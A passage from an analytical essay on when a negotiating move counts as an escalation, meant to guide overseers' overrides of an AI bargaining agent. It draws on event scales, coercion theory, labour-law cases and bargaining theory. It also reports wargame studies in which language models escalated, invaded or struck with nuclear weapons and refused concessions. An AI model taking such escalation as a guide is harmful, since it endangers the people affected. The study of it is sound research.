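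Their alternative is a statistical model that infers how intense each event was from the type of act, the number of casualties and the kinds of people on each side. The model fitted the data best with only five levels of intensity. It still needs some aspects of an event to have a natural order, as the number of casualties does. Most moves in a commercial negotiation cause no casualties, so a scale of this kind would have much less information to use there.

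Someone has to classify an act before anyone can look up its value. In *The Statistical Characteristics of Event Data*, Schrodt and Gerner (2000) explain that human coders mostly confuse neighbouring categories. They may mistake a trade agreement for a cultural exchange but are unlikely to mistake it for a war. The categories they confuse include commenting, protesting and rejecting, which are worth −0.2, −2.4 and −4.0 on Goldstein's scale. Coders may therefore agree that a statement is unfriendly but disagree about whether it rejects the offer, and that distinction is important in a negotiation.

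The same words can also mean different things in different places. Schrodt and Gerner cite the claim, from popular books on business negotiation, that a Japanese negotiator who promises to consider a proposal usually means no, while an American who says "We can't possibly work with that" may be close to agreeing. Coders can allow for this if speakers have consistent habits and the coders know them. An AI agent that negotiates with thousands of strangers may not know their habits or whether they are consistent.

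In *What Is Escalation?*, Douglass, Gartzke and colleagues (2024) classified acts by what came after them instead of asking people how hostile the acts were. They studied 475 international crises and treated an act as escalatory if it pointed to a longer crisis, measured by the number of steps left in a written account of that crisis. Some results match intuition. Ultimatums and breaking off talks pointed to longer crises, while mediation and offers without conditions pointed to an earlier end.

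But new military alliances, which the researchers had classed as cooperative, were the strongest sign of a longer crisis, while battles and attacks were a weaker sign of an earlier end. The researchers suggest that fighting shows both sides who would win, which makes further fighting less attractive, while a new alliance adds uncertainty.

They stress that these are only correlations. Mediation, for instance, may simply start when a crisis is already winding down. A crisis can also end quickly because one side has crushed the other, so an override based on the length of a dispute might approve an overwhelming attack as conciliatory. The study shows that even in real crises, the harm a move does can be very different from the risk of what follows it.

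### Scoring language models

AI researchers have borrowed these scales to study how language models behave in simulated crises. The early case is the experiment by Rivera and colleagues. They had eight AI agents play rival countries over 14 simulated days, with all eight agents running on the same model in each run. The agents chose from 27 acts, which the researchers had sorted into six classes:

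| Class of act | Score | Example |
|---|---|---|
| De-escalation | −2 | starting peace negotiations |
| Status quo | 0 | waiting |
| Posturing | 4 | a military exercise |
| Non-violent escalation | 12 | public criticism |
| Violent escalation | 28 | an invasion |
| Nuclear escalation | 60 | a nuclear strike |

The researchers gave each act a single score based on estimated harm to people, damage to international relations and risk of retaliation. A cyberattack on critical infrastructure scores 12, the same as publicly criticising another country. They added up the scores of a country's acts to get its daily score, so five public criticisms count as much as one full nuclear attack.

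All five models escalated at the start, and none showed a statistically significant de-escalation over the 14 days. GPT-3.5 rose the most in the scenario without an initial conflict, from an average score of 10.15 to 26.02. But the scores can give a misleading picture of which models are dangerous. These are the results for two of the models in the same scenario:

| | GPT-4 | Llama-2-Chat |
|---|---|---|
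| Non-violent hostile acts per run | 36.5 | 7.0 |
| Violent acts per run, other than nuclear | 0 | 6.0 |
| Nuclear strikes per run | 0 | 0.4 |
| Average escalation score | 9.78 | 4.44 |

GPT-4 scored more than twice as high as a model that invaded other countries and sometimes used nuclear weapons, because GPT-4 committed many minor hostile acts. Rivera and colleagues describe GPT-4 as one of the models most averse to escalation and Llama-2 as one of the most prone to it, which fits the counts of violent acts but contradicts the average scores. These models are long out of date, but adding up scores would cause the same problem with newer ones.

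Later work covers a wider range of models and measures. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) cites tests in which the small model Llama 3.1 8B escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) builds on the design of Rivera and colleagues but assesses legal risk and moral harm, which separates how bad an act is from what it may provoke.

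*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) has eight models play a dispute over Greenland with eight possible acts. It estimates several parameters from each model's choices instead of relying on one total. It also matches the acts to the categories of a dataset on real crises, to compare the models with human leaders in territorial disputes from 1945 to 2015. Such a comparison can show whether a model is more aggressive than those leaders were, but it depends on someone deciding which acts are equivalent.

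Payne gave his three models verbal descriptions of the 30 steps, without scores or an explicit order. He compared the highest step that each model reached in each game. GPT-5.2's median was 175 (the deployment of tactical nuclear weapons) in games without a deadline and 900 in games with one. Claude Sonnet 4's median was around 850 in both.

The scores also affected the game itself, because the side whose act scored higher in a turn generally gained territory in proportion to the gap. This partly explains why the models refused to make concessions, since a conciliatory act would usually have lost them territory.

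Payne's ladder scores a threat to destroy major cities at 850 and an actual tactical nuclear strike on a military target at 450. Suppose an override used these scores and an agent was threatening an enemy's cities. The agent's overseers could order the tactical strike instead, and the score would fall by 400 points. Measured by harm, this would be a huge escalation, because the threat had not yet killed anybody. One could defend the threat's higher score as a measure of what might follow, but the override's rules need to specify whether the scores measure that or the harm already done.

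The order can reverse during a game. When Payne's simulation works out who gains territory, it counts the threat against cities as only 350 until one side has used a nuclear weapon. The same threat therefore ranks below the strike before that point and above it afterwards. The rule reflects the sensible idea that threats of nuclear war carry more weight once someone has shown a willingness to use nuclear weapons.

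Payne also built accidents into the game. Each nuclear-level act had a 5 to 15% chance of moving up by one to three steps, and only the side that suffered the accident knew it was an accident. In one game GPT-5.2 chose a series of limited strikes, which it called "controlled", and an accident turned them into an all-out attack. To its opponent, this attack looked the same as an intentional one. A scale based on harm would rank accidental and intentional attacks alike, but the side that knows about the accident would judge them very differently.

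A's overseers can most safely compare different amounts of the same act. Shortening the threatened closure of the canal from a month to a week would reduce the water B loses if A carries out the threat, and B is unlikely to see the change as more hostile. The risk still might not fall, because B may find a short closure easier to believe. Replacing the closure with a grain boycott is much harder to judge. The overseers would need to know how much B depends on selling grain and how it would react to losing the trade, and they can't get that from any published scale.

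## When is taking back an offer or a promise an escalation?

Taking back an offer seems easier to judge than swapping one hostile act for another, because the overseers only have to compare what B could get before with what it can get now. Suppose A withdraws its offer of 40 units before B has replied, and still intends to close the canal unless the two sides reach a deal. With no offer left to accept, B cannot prevent the closure, so the position drops from (40, 5) to (5, 5). Under the reply-by-reply test this is an escalation. It is also pointless, because a threat can influence B only if B has some way to comply.

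The case is less clear if A dropped the canal threat some time ago. Taking back the offer then moves the position from (40, 25) to (25, 25). (Dropping the offer and the threat in a single move amounts to walking away, which is a separate problem.) The test still counts the withdrawal as an escalation, because accepting used to bring B 40 units and now brings 25. But B has what it had before the talks began, and A could fairly protest that it never owed B more. B could answer that it had already cancelled an order for new pumps because it was counting on the water. They disagree about whether to compare B's 25 units with what it had before the talks or with what A had offered.

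### What the other side expected

*The Power of Positive Sanctions* (Baldwin, 1971) defines rewards and punishments relative to the other side's *baseline of expectations*. When one side, A, begins trying to influence another, B, the baseline is how B expects to fare at that moment in the things it values. A reward leaves B better off than this baseline, and a punishment leaves B worse off. A $100 bonus is therefore a punishment for a worker who expected $200, and a threat to cut someone's salary by $100 is not a threat if that person expected to lose $200.

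His best example is the sentence "No bonus for you tomorrow unless you work hard today". This is a threat on the day before a firm traditionally hands out its Christmas bonuses, when workers expect one. On the day after, nobody expects another bonus, so withholding one takes nothing away and the sentence is closer to a promise. By this standard, A punishes B by withdrawing the offer of 40 only if B was counting on it.

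One of three mistakes Baldwin warned of in applying the idea is forgetting that B's expectations are the ones that matter. Many Americans saw their foreign aid as a reward, while many of the countries receiving it saw it differently. Overseers are prone to this mistake because they know what their agent offered but can only guess what B had come to expect.

Another mistake is to switch baselines partway through a comparison. The political scientist Robert Dahl had argued that a very large reward can work like a penalty, because once B expects to receive it, B stands to lose it by refusing. Baldwin objected that Dahl judged threats by what B expected before A tried to influence it, but rewards by what B expected afterwards. A makes the offer to change B's expectations, so almost any reward will look like a penalty if it is judged after B has come to expect it.

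Baldwin accepted that baselines move, writing that "today's reward may lay the groundwork for tomorrow's threat", and this makes a withdrawn offer hard to classify. If A's attempt to influence B began with the talks, B expected 25 units then, and the withdrawal returns it to that baseline. If A withdraws the offer to frighten B into settling for 35, this looks like a new attempt, and by now B may well expect 40. Nobody can apply Baldwin's definition to the withdrawal without first deciding where one attempt ends and the next begins.

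The same question of timing lay behind Baldwin's disagreement with Schelling over threats that compel by inflicting the punishment until the other side acts. The example is a person who tips a boat and will stop only if the passenger rows. Schelling called this a threat. Baldwin thought it clearer to describe two steps, in which the person first punishes the passenger, lowering the passenger's expectations, and then offers a reward, which is to stop. He pointed out that most people see a difference between offering to pull a thorn out of someone's foot and threatening to stick one in.

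Overseers may step in after a crisis has begun, so Baldwin's two steps suit them better. Suppose the agent has already closed the canal and demands 20 units to reopen it. If the overseers order it to reopen the canal for 10, they make a concession, because B is better off than it was that morning, though still worse off than before the closure. The record has to include the closure too, because listing only the concession would make A look generous.

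The last mistake is to treat every promise as a threat. The argument is that "I will reward you if you comply" implies "I will not reward you if you don't", and Schelling concluded that threats and promises were two aspects of one tactic. Baldwin replied that withholding a reward is a punishment only when B already expected the reward. He therefore added a third kind of commitment, the *assurance*, which is a commitment neither to reward nor to punish. A can promise B 40 units for signing and assure B that it will keep its 25 if it doesn't sign. The distinction matters for a concession-only override, because if every promise contained a threat, overseers could never improve an offer without also adding a threat.

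### Other baselines

Philosophers met the same problem when studying coercion, since many of them hold that threats coerce people and offers do not. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* gives the example of a man selling a first edition of *On Liberty* to someone who cannot bear to live without it. The seller asks an exorbitant price and will otherwise keep the book, so in a sense he is backing a demand with a threat. Most people would not call this coercion. The usual explanation is that the buyer is no worse off than before, but this works only if everyone agrees what "before" means.

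The modern discussion starts with a 1969 article by Robert Nozick, who argued that a threat makes things worse than the normal and expected course of events, and an offer makes them better. *Coercion* (2026), a handout for a university ethics course, discusses two of his cases about an addict. In one, the addict's regular supplier will not sell to him today unless he beats somebody up. In the other, a stranger proposes the same exchange. For Nozick, the stranger only makes an offer, but the supplier also makes a threat, because the addict could normally expect to buy the drug from him.

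The handout's objection is that a break with routine is not enough to make a threat. If a shop has sold bread for 10 lira all year and then raises the price steeply, its customers may think the new price unfair, but the shop has not threatened them. The objection applies to withdrawn offers too, since they also break with what went before.

Nozick saw that what normally happens may be wrong. Kiener's encyclopedia entry *Coercion* describes Nozick's example of an owner who beats a slave every morning for reasons unrelated to the slave's behaviour. One day the owner says he will not beat the slave the next day if, and only if, the slave does a particular thing. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires, since nobody should beat the slave at all.

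When the normal and moral baselines differ in this way, Nozick used whichever one the recipient prefers, so he counted the owner's proposal as a threat. Kiener notes that Daniel Lyons criticised Nozick for giving the recipient's preference so much weight. In bargaining, this rule would strongly favour the side that received the offer, because whenever custom and duty differ on whether an offer should stay open, that side will prefer the baseline that keeps it open.

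Harry Frankfurt's *subtraction baseline* is what would have happened if the proposer had never intervened. According to a handout on Frankfurt from the same course, also called *Coercion* (2026), he designed it for cases like the merchant who raises his prices. The customers are worse off than they were last week, but dealing with the merchant at the new price leaves them no worse off than having no dealings with him, so he is making a poorer offer, not a threat.

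Frankfurt allowed an exception for people who have someone in their power. Refusing a benefit becomes a threat if the other person cannot readily get it elsewhere, needs it to avoid a serious decline in welfare, and faces an unfair or improper price. The addict's supplier meets these conditions when he demands a beating as payment, while a baker with a rival next door does not. In the water dispute, suppose B needs 30 units to keep its hospital running, its wells give 25, and nobody else has water to sell. If A then refused to sell except at an unfair price, that would be a threat even if A had never mentioned the canal. In the cases that matter most, applying Frankfurt's baseline therefore takes a judgment about fairness as well as facts.

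Alan Wertheimer kept several baselines for telling offers from threats. *Coercion and coercive offers* (2026), another handout from the course, lists his three tests and a case in which they can give different answers. A man proposes to rescue a drowning swimmer for $10,000. Under the *statistical test*, which projects the swimmer's present situation forward, this is an offer because the swimmer would otherwise drown. Under the *moral test*, it is a threat if the man has a duty to rescue the swimmer for nothing. Under the *phenomenological test*, the answer depends on how the swimmer experiences the proposal.

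The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* describes Wertheimer's view that several baselines are useful and that the choice between them depends on what is at issue. A court may need to know whether a threat was wrongful or whether a signature was voluntary. The overseers' rule for overrides is meant only to stop them from making the agent's position more hostile than they found it, so the natural baseline is the agent's position just before they step in.

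Another approach would avoid baselines and look at what the stronger party can do. *Of Theories of Coercion* argues that philosophers have concentrated too much on the victim's situation and too little on the coercer's powers, such as what damage a gunman can do and how likely he is to do it. Overseers know far more about their own agent's powers than about B's expectations. By this standard, closing the canal uses a power to damage B, while withdrawing an offer only withholds A's own water. But the approach gives less help in ranking two withdrawals, because it would be hard to explain by looking only at A why taking back an offer is worse when the other district has dry wells than when it has full reservoirs.

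### Deadlines

The baselines disagree less often than this might suggest, as one withdrawn offer shows. The canal stays open throughout. B has 25 units from its wells and expected no more than that when the talks began. A offers B 40 units. The table compares three ways the offer might end.

| Baseline | A promises to hold the offer until Friday, then withdraws it on Wednesday | A gives no date and withdraws it on Wednesday | A announces that the offer ends on Friday, and it does |
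|---|---|---|---|
| A's position just before the change | worse for B | worse for B | no change |
| What B expected when the talks began (Baldwin) | no worse | no worse | no worse |
| What B expected just before the offer ended (Baldwin, if A is making a new attempt) | worse | worse if B was counting on it | no worse |
| What normally happens (Nozick, and Wertheimer's statistical test) | worse | depends on local custom | no worse |
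| What A owes B (Nozick and Wertheimer's moral baselines) | worse | no worse, unless B had a right to the water | no worse |
| What B would have without A (Frankfurt) | no worse | no worse | no worse |

Under every baseline, an offer that ends on its announced date does not harm B. The baselines differ on early withdrawal. Under those set at a time before the offer, A does not harm B by taking back water that B never had. This is too lenient for an override, because the overseers could then withdraw any offer at any time and B would have no reason to trust the agent's offers, which is the problem the design was supposed to avoid.

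The reply-by-reply test can account for deadlines if waiting counts as one of B's replies. B's position then consists of three payoffs: what it gets if it accepts now, if it waits until next week, and if it refuses.

- With no offer, the position is (25, 25, 25).
- With an offer of 40 that has no time limit, it is (40, 40, 25).
- With an offer of 40 that ends on Friday, it is (40, 25, 25).

A bargainer who has made no offer and then makes one that expires on Friday is conceding. A bargainer who already has an open-ended offer on the table and then announces that it will expire on Friday is escalating, because the other side, B, loses 15 units by waiting and gains nothing from any other reply. Both end with the same offer on the table, so the test classifies moves, not positions. Overseers therefore cannot tell whether a deadline is hostile without knowing what offer, if any, came before it.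 Overseers can safely extend a deadline but not shorten one.

Letting an offer expire at its announced deadline is not a move, because the end date was already part of the standing position. The exception is an offer that the agent habitually renews. Suppose A has offered 40 units until Friday and renewed the offer every Friday for ten weeks. In the eleventh week, the overseers order the agent to let it lapse. This is a move, because although the offer ended on its stated date, B had as much reason to expect a renewal as the workers had to expect a Christmas bonus.

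The overseers can catch this by comparing what the agent does under the order with what it would have done without one. If the agent was about to renew, an order not to renew is a withdrawal. Looking at the agent's plans, or asking it, is easier than finding out what B expects, but the comparison is only as reliable as the agent's account of itself.

### Broken promises

An offer is open to B until A withdraws it, whereas a promise commits A to do something in the future, often after B has done its own part. Suppose that, under an older agreement, B lets the canal cross its land and A pays for the upkeep of B's wells in return. The upkeep is worth 5 units of water a year to B whether or not it accepts the present offer. If A stops paying, the starting position changes from (40, 5) to (35, 0). B then loses 5 units whichever reply it gives, so this is rightly an escalation under the test.

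Anyone who uses Frankfurt's baseline to judge a broken promise has to leave out both what B was promised and what B gave in return. If B had never dealt with A, it would not have had the upkeep money, but it also would not have had a canal across its land. The baseline may seem to excuse A if only the money is counted.

The harm is clearer when A promises to keep the canal open all summer if B signs, then closes it after B signs. B was due 40 units. If the closure reduces that by 20, the same loss it would have caused without a deal, B ends up with 20, less than the 25 it would have had if it had never entered the talks. The closure counts as a harm under every baseline in the table above, provided that B had a right to rely on the signed agreement and that such agreements normally hold.

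Baldwin identified a reason why promises are particularly tempting to break. A threat is most burdensome to A when it fails and A has to carry it out, but a promise is most burdensome when it succeeds, because A has to keep it after already getting what it wanted from B. An agent that weighed only the present deal would often do better to default, which is one more reason to forbid overseers from ordering a default on its behalf.

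The loss of 5 units also understates the harm to B, because B has less reason to believe A's next promise. If B accepts the offer after A has stopped paying for upkeep, its 35 units consist of 20 from its own neglected wells and 15 that A has yet to deliver. If B now puts the chance of delivery at 60%, it will value those 15 units at 9 and the whole deal at 29. B therefore sees accepting as 11 units worse than before, while the test counts only the drop from 40 to 35.

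B's doubt also reduces the value of every later concession. If A's overseers add 10 units to the offer, B will value the addition at 6. To make B feel as well treated as it would with 15 certain units, they would have to promise 25. The damage to A's threats may be much smaller, since B has learned only that A breaks its word when keeping it would mean giving up a lot, and closing the canal in anger is a different kind of act. Breaking promises can therefore make an agent's offers ineffective while its threats still work, which is especially bad for overseers who can use only concessions.

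Baldwin called the lasting damage from punishments the *scar effect*. If A uses negative sanctions on B today, B will tend to be less willing to cooperate with A in the future. His example was Czechoslovakia's memory of Soviet intervention. He distinguished this from the *spill-over effect*, in which a punishment over one issue spoils cooperation on others under discussion at the same time. He offered both as hypotheses, supported by earlier psychological work, and did not estimate their size. The 60% in the water example is also only an illustration.

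If B doubts A's word, the overseers can do better by handing over 10 units of water before B signs. B values these units at the full 10 and keeps them whatever it replies, so handing them over is a concession under the test. B would value the same 10 units at 6 if they were promised for next month. But B may take the water and still refuse the deal.

### How American labour law treats a step back

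Employers and unions often take back offers, and the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the American agency that rules on their disputes, has had to decide when they may. The law requires both sides to bargain in good faith, but the NLRB's *Altura Communication Solutions, LLC* (2020) quotes the statute as saying that this does not "require the making of a concession". A party may stand firm on a position that it thinks is fair, or that it thinks it is strong enough to win. The Board looks at all of a party's conduct to decide whether the party was trying to prevent any agreement.

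The rules on taking back terms become stricter as the terms become firmer. The NLRB's guide for employers, *Bargaining in good faith with employees' union representative*, says an employer may bargain hard if it is sincerely seeking an agreement. Once there is a contract, the employer may not change any of its terms without the union's consent, and either side may refuse to discuss a change. Much of the litigation has been about *tentative agreements*, which fall between a proposal and a contract because the two sides have settled single items while the rest remains open.

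The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas and neighbouring states, decided *San Antonio Machine & Supply Corporation v. National Labor Relations Board* in 1966. A plumbing supplier and the steelworkers' union had spent several weeks settling the non-economic parts of a contract, and both sides were optimistic. The company then hired a management consultant and, on 23 May 1963, presented a new draft that was worse for the workers on many points.

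| Term | Before | Draft of 23 May |
|---|---|---|
| Time a worker must spend on a temporary job before earning its higher pay | 30 minutes | 2 hours |
| Probation for new employees | 60 days | 90 days |
| Promotion from within a department | company policy | company policy "where practicable" |
| Vacation credit for time lost to injuries at work | yes | removed |

The rows on temporary jobs and vacations concern terms that, according to the union, both sides had accepted. The other two rows show changes to a proposal the company had made three weeks earlier, when the company told the union it could live with those terms itself.

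The company argued that the agreements were only tentative, so it was free to drop them. The court answered that different rules determine whether two parties have a contract and whether they bargained in good faith. It upheld the Board's finding of bad faith, which rested on the company's changing its position abruptly without announcing a reason. The judges added that the same seniority terms might have been perfectly acceptable in another context. As in the test with three replies, the judgment concerned the move rather than the position it led to.

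A withdrawal can also contribute to a strike. At the end of a meeting on 26 May, the union negotiator told the company that the parties were further apart than when they started and that the union would strike. The workers struck the next day. A week later he offered to end the strike if the company would restore the tentative agreements as a basis for further talks. The strike lasted until November. The company and the union were also deadlocked over seniority, but the court accepted that the withdrawal was one cause of the strike.

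Yet a party can lawfully retreat from its earlier position. The National Law Review describes a 2014 case in which a transport union's negotiators put an employer's final offer to a vote. The workers overwhelmingly rejected it and authorised a strike. The union then raised its demands and reopened items already agreed. The office that decides which charges the NLRB will prosecute dismissed the employer's complaint. It reasoned that the vote had strengthened the union's bargaining position, that many of the new demands answered specific objections from the workers, and that none was so harsh or vindictive as to suggest bad faith. It added that an employer that has survived a strike may likewise offer less generous terms. A decision not to prosecute carries less weight than a Board ruling.

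In both cases, the other party was offered worse terms after the original ones had seemed settled. But the union could point to a vote and the objections behind it as its reasons, whereas the plumbing company gave no explanation.

An employer may offer less after a strike, but threatening beforehand to do so can be illegal. In *PRC Recording* (1986), the Board found that an employer had broken the law by announcing that it would replace its last offer with a worse one if the workers turned down the existing offer and went on strike. The employer had called this an economic forecast, but the Board considered it a threat of retaliation.

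Nozick drew a similar line between threats and warnings, using the example of an employer who tells workers before a union vote that he will close the business if the union wins. This is a threat if he would prefer to stay open and has committed himself to closing in order to sway the vote. It is a warning if he would rather close than deal with a union and says so only to inform them. The case is harder to classify if he really would close but announces it to discourage them from voting for the union. In the water dispute, A warns B if it says that a drought would make 40 units impossible to supply, and threatens B if it says that it will cut the offer to 30 if B complains to the newspapers.

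In *Inland Waters Pollution Control, Inc* (July 2026), the NLRB ruled by two votes to one that a harsh proposal made openly at the bargaining table was not an unlawful threat. The company, which repairs sewers in Detroit, had proposed a clause that would let it discipline or dismiss employees for "baseless, malicious or harassing" grievances. One of its lawyers told the union's chief steward, who was at the meeting, that he filed too many. The majority knew of no case in which simply making a bargaining proposal had been an unlawful threat, and distinguished *PRC Recording* because the employer in that case had expressly threatened to retaliate. The dissenting member called the clause "a threat cloaked in the garb of a bargaining proposal". The Board did find that the company had unlawfully dismissed the steward some months after the meeting.

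The majority's distinction is reasonable as a matter of form, since a union can refuse a proposed clause and carry on as before. But the dissent has a point that the steward heard the company say, face to face, that it wanted the power to dismiss people for doing what he did. An override that examined only the offered terms would miss this kind of message.

A proposal can also be so poor that the Board infers the party making it does not want a deal. In *Altura* a telephone-equipment company sought almost complete control over pay, hours and benefits, and in a later dispute the *Pittsburgh Post-Gazette* sought similar powers over its journalists' work. The Board compares such proposals with having no contract. The NLRB's *Brief for the Federal Respondent in Opposition* (2026), which asked the Supreme Court not to hear the newspaper's appeal, explains why having no contract can be better for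 a union. Even without one, the law gives a union the right to notice and bargaining before an employer changes important terms, and the union would have given up that right under the newspaper's proposals. An appeals court had upheld the finding of bad faith against the newspaper in November 2025. In the water dispute without the canal threat, the equivalent is an offer that leaves B with less than 25 units.

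Whether withdrawing a clause is an escalation can depend on the other clauses, because parties trade them against one another. The law firm Proskauer advises employers that a ban on strikes is usually acceptable when it comes with binding arbitration, but that removing one without the other may look like an attempt to undermine the talks. Overseers reviewing a withdrawn term would have to check what B had given in exchange for it. If A takes back a promise of arbitration but leaves B's promise not to sue in place, B is worse off even though A still offers 40 units of water.

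The tribunals' method is thorough and slow. The *San Antonio* decision came three years after the withdrawal. The Detroit company made its proposal in December 2020, and the NLRB's docket for *Inland Waters Pollution Control, Inc* shows court filings as late as November 2026. The Board's views also change with its membership. Mondaq's *Relief May Soon Be On The Way For Employers Before The NLRB* reports that in August its General Counsel, who acts as the agency's prosecutor, listed past decisions that she wants a new majority to reverse. Overseers cannot make a judgment based on the whole course of a negotiation, including each side's motives, in a few minutes.

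An agent's overseers can offer the 40 units again, a remedy that the Board lacks. In *San Antonio* the Board could order the company to bargain and to take back the strikers, but it could not write the lost terms into a contract. Mondaq's *NLRB Declines To Overrule Ex-Cell-O* (2026) describes a February 2026 decision in which the Board refused to make employers pay for a lost opportunity to bargain, partly because the statute bars it from imposing contract terms, even indirectly.

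The override's rule also requires less attention to motives than a tribunal's test does. Tribunals consider whether a withdrawal was justified, but the rule depends only on whether it leaves B worse off than the agent's position a moment earlier. If a drought halves A's supply, A may be unable to deliver the 40 units it has offered, but withdrawing the offer would still be an escalation, so the overseers could not order it. The agent itself could withdraw the offer, since the rule restricts only the overseers. If it didn't, A would have to break a promise as soon as B accepted. The best protection is to write the condition into the offer from the start, as in "40 units, unless the reservoir falls below half". B then knows what it is being offered, and A can supply less in a drought without taking anything back.

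## Is walking away an escalation?

If A leaves the talks and keeps the canal open, it takes back its offer and drops its threat in a single move. B loses the chance of 40 units and escapes the danger of ending up with 5. Goldstein's scale of international events treats walking out as plainly hostile, but people use "walking away" for several different acts:

- In a *pause*, A suspends the talks and expects to return to them.
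- In a *peaceful exit*, A ends the talks for good, and each side falls back on its outside option.
- In a *hostile exit*, A ends the talks and also harms B, here by closing the canal.
- In a *threatened exit*, A stays at the table but declares that it will leave unless B accepts.

The table shows how each act affects B's payoffs, assuming that the units are a year's supply that flows evenly and that A neither delivers new water nor closes the canal during a one-month pause.

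| Act by A | B's payoff if it would have accepted | B's payoff if it would have refused | Result of the reply-by-reply test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 40 | 5 | |
| Pause for one month | 38.8 | 6.7 | unranked |
| Peaceful exit | 25 | 25 | unranked |
| Hostile exit | 5 | 5 | escalation |
| Threat to leave, replacing the threat to close the canal | 40 | 25 | concession |

A pause is a temporary exit. B lives on its own wells for one month, whichever reply it was going to give, so both payoffs move one-twelfth of the way towards 25. A willing B loses some water, while an unwilling B gets a month's reprieve.

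The threat to leave is a concession here only because it replaces a worse threat. If A had made no threats and set no time limit on its offer, announcing that it would leave on Friday would be an escalation, like any new deadline.

### Why the test cannot rank a peaceful exit

As before, B gets a if it accepts and r if it refuses. Let n be what B would have if the two sides had no dealings. A peaceful exit replaces both a and r with n. If the offer is better for B than no deal (a > n), the exit cannot be a concession, because B loses by it if it would have accepted. If the threat is worse for B than no deal (r < n), the exit cannot be an escalation, because B gains by it if it would have refused. In the quarrel over water, a is 40, n is 25 and r is 5, so B loses 15 units by the exit if it would have accepted and gains 20 if it would have refused.

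An exit is hard to rank as an escalation or a concession only when the position being left combines an attractive offer with a threat. Without a threat, r equals n, and a peaceful exit from a good offer is an escalation. If the offer is worse for B than no deal, as some employers' proposals are for a union, leaving is a concession.

A peaceful exit combines a concession with an escalation. Overseers who leave peacefully drop the threat, which is a concession, and withdraw the offer, which is an escalation. If they only want to get rid of the threat, they can drop it and keep the offer open without leaving.

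Other criteria do rank the exit, but in opposite ways. Leaving is a concession if we judge only by B's worst case, which improves from 5 to 25. It is an escalation if we assume that B gives its best reply, because B would have accepted the 40 and now gets 25.

A third criterion compares B's expected payoff before and after the exit. If B would have accepted with probability p, its expected payoff before the exit is 40p + 5(1 − p), or 5 + 35p. After the exit it is 25 for certain. Leaving is a concession only if 5 + 35p is less than 25, which requires p to be below 4/7, or about 57%.

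This answer depends on how likely A was to carry out the threat. If there was only an even chance of a closure, B could expect 15 units from refusing, and the threshold for p falls to 40%. If A was bluffing, B would have received 25 units by refusing, and leaving is an escalation whenever B had any chance of accepting.

The overseers would have to estimate both probabilities, and the one about B's reply depends on things only B knows. Overseers who were tired of the talks could easily persuade themselves that B would refuse. The worst-case criterion is harder to distort, because it needs only the payoffs, and it suits people who mainly fear a ruined canal. But it gives no weight to the deal B might have signed.

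### When a threat to leave has force

Bargaining theory deals more with threats to walk away than with actual exits. Muthoo's *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory* (2000) gives the example of Aruna, who would sell her house for anything over £50,000, and Mohan, who would pay up to £70,000. If they are equally impatient, they will probably settle on £60,000. If another buyer makes Aruna a fixed offer of £59,000, she may threaten to take it, but Mohan can ignore the threat because she would rather have his £60,000. If the other buyer offers £62,000 instead, Mohan has to match it.

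Economists call this the *outside option principle*. A party's outside option changes the deal only if it is better than what the party would have got without it. The principle replaced an older method, which treated the outside option as what a party gets if the talks fail and split the gain above it. Under that method, an offer of £59,000 would raise Mohan's price to £64,500, halfway between £59,000 and £70,000.

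The principle concerns what A would do, not how much B would suffer. Muthoo illustrates this with a thief who has stolen a million dollars and a corrupt policeman who catches him. However harsh the penalty, the thief pays a bribe of only half a million, because both know that the policeman, who would get nothing by reporting him, would rather take the half million.

Without the threat to close the canal, equally patient districts would settle on 50 units of water each. A's threat to go back to its own wells would not be credible, since it would then have only 25. If a town downstream would pay A something A values at 60 units, A could hold out for 60 and B would get 40, which are the terms A is offering. B's overseers could not tell from the offer alone whether A had a buyer downstream or was relying on the threat to close the canal.

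This changes if A is an AI agent that can commit to leaving unless it receives 70 units, because B would then do better to accept 30 than to go back to its 25. The commitment would work like the bet Schelling's house buyer made. Cancelling such a commitment is a concession, provided that A keeps negotiating.

The experimental evidence for the principle is mixed. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton's *An outside option experiment* (1989) found that it predicted bargaining outcomes well compared with the older method. But Kahn and Murnighan's *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options* (1993) varied outside options together with the cost of delay, the chance of a breakdown and who moved first, and its data largely refuted the game-theoretic predictions. People without an outside option demanded more than the theory predicted, people with one seemed to expect this, and the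 outcomes were often wasteful. Still, behaviour tended to differ more between situations where the theory predicted larger differences.

In a later experiment with far fewer restrictions, reported in *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining*, Navarro and Veszteg (2020) gave pairs of participants in Paris and Tokyo five minutes to divide 150 virtual hens, whose eggs earned them real money. Participants could chat, make and withdraw proposals, and quit whenever they liked. If they failed to agree, each received a fixed number of hens. The rule that came closest to the agreements on average was "deal me out", a form of the outside option principle. It splits the money equally unless one party would do better without a deal, in which case it picks the acceptable deal nearest to an equal split.

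Yet the most common agreement was a plain equal split, and some participants accepted one even when they would have earned more without a deal. They did so fairly often when the equal split cost them up to 44% of their no-deal earnings, but rarely when it cost 62% or more. The participants were mostly students playing for about ten euros, so companies may be quicker to leave. Still, the results suggest that overseers should not assume a human bargainer will walk out whenever leaving would earn them more.

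The theory also depends on how people leave. In the model that Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein present in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (1989), a party can leave only after refusing an offer from the other side, so the other side always has a last chance to save the talks. They contrast this with markets in which people make binding deals quickly by telephone, where a party can make an offer, hear a refusal and hang up. In a model of that kind by Avner Shaked, the threat that an offer is final may or may not be credible, depending on what each side expects of the other. Software agents that exchange messages in seconds and can cut contact at any point look more like the telephone traders.

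The principle is also less reliable when the outside option is itself a negotiation. *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle* (Abreu and Manea, 2025) studies a seller with one item and two possible buyers. Suppose the item is worth 100 to one buyer and 70 to the other. The principle predicts that the seller will sell to the first buyer for about 70. But if the parties are very patient and can react to what happened in earlier rounds, the model allows any price from 50 to 100.

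Some of the high prices depend on the seller's threat to delay the sale, since the seller doesn't intend to leave for good. The first buyer accepts a bad price because, after a refusal, the seller would spend time in fruitless talks with the second buyer before coming back. Abreu and Manea recover the principle by adding two restrictions, one of which rules out a seller who approaches a buyer hoping the talks will fail.

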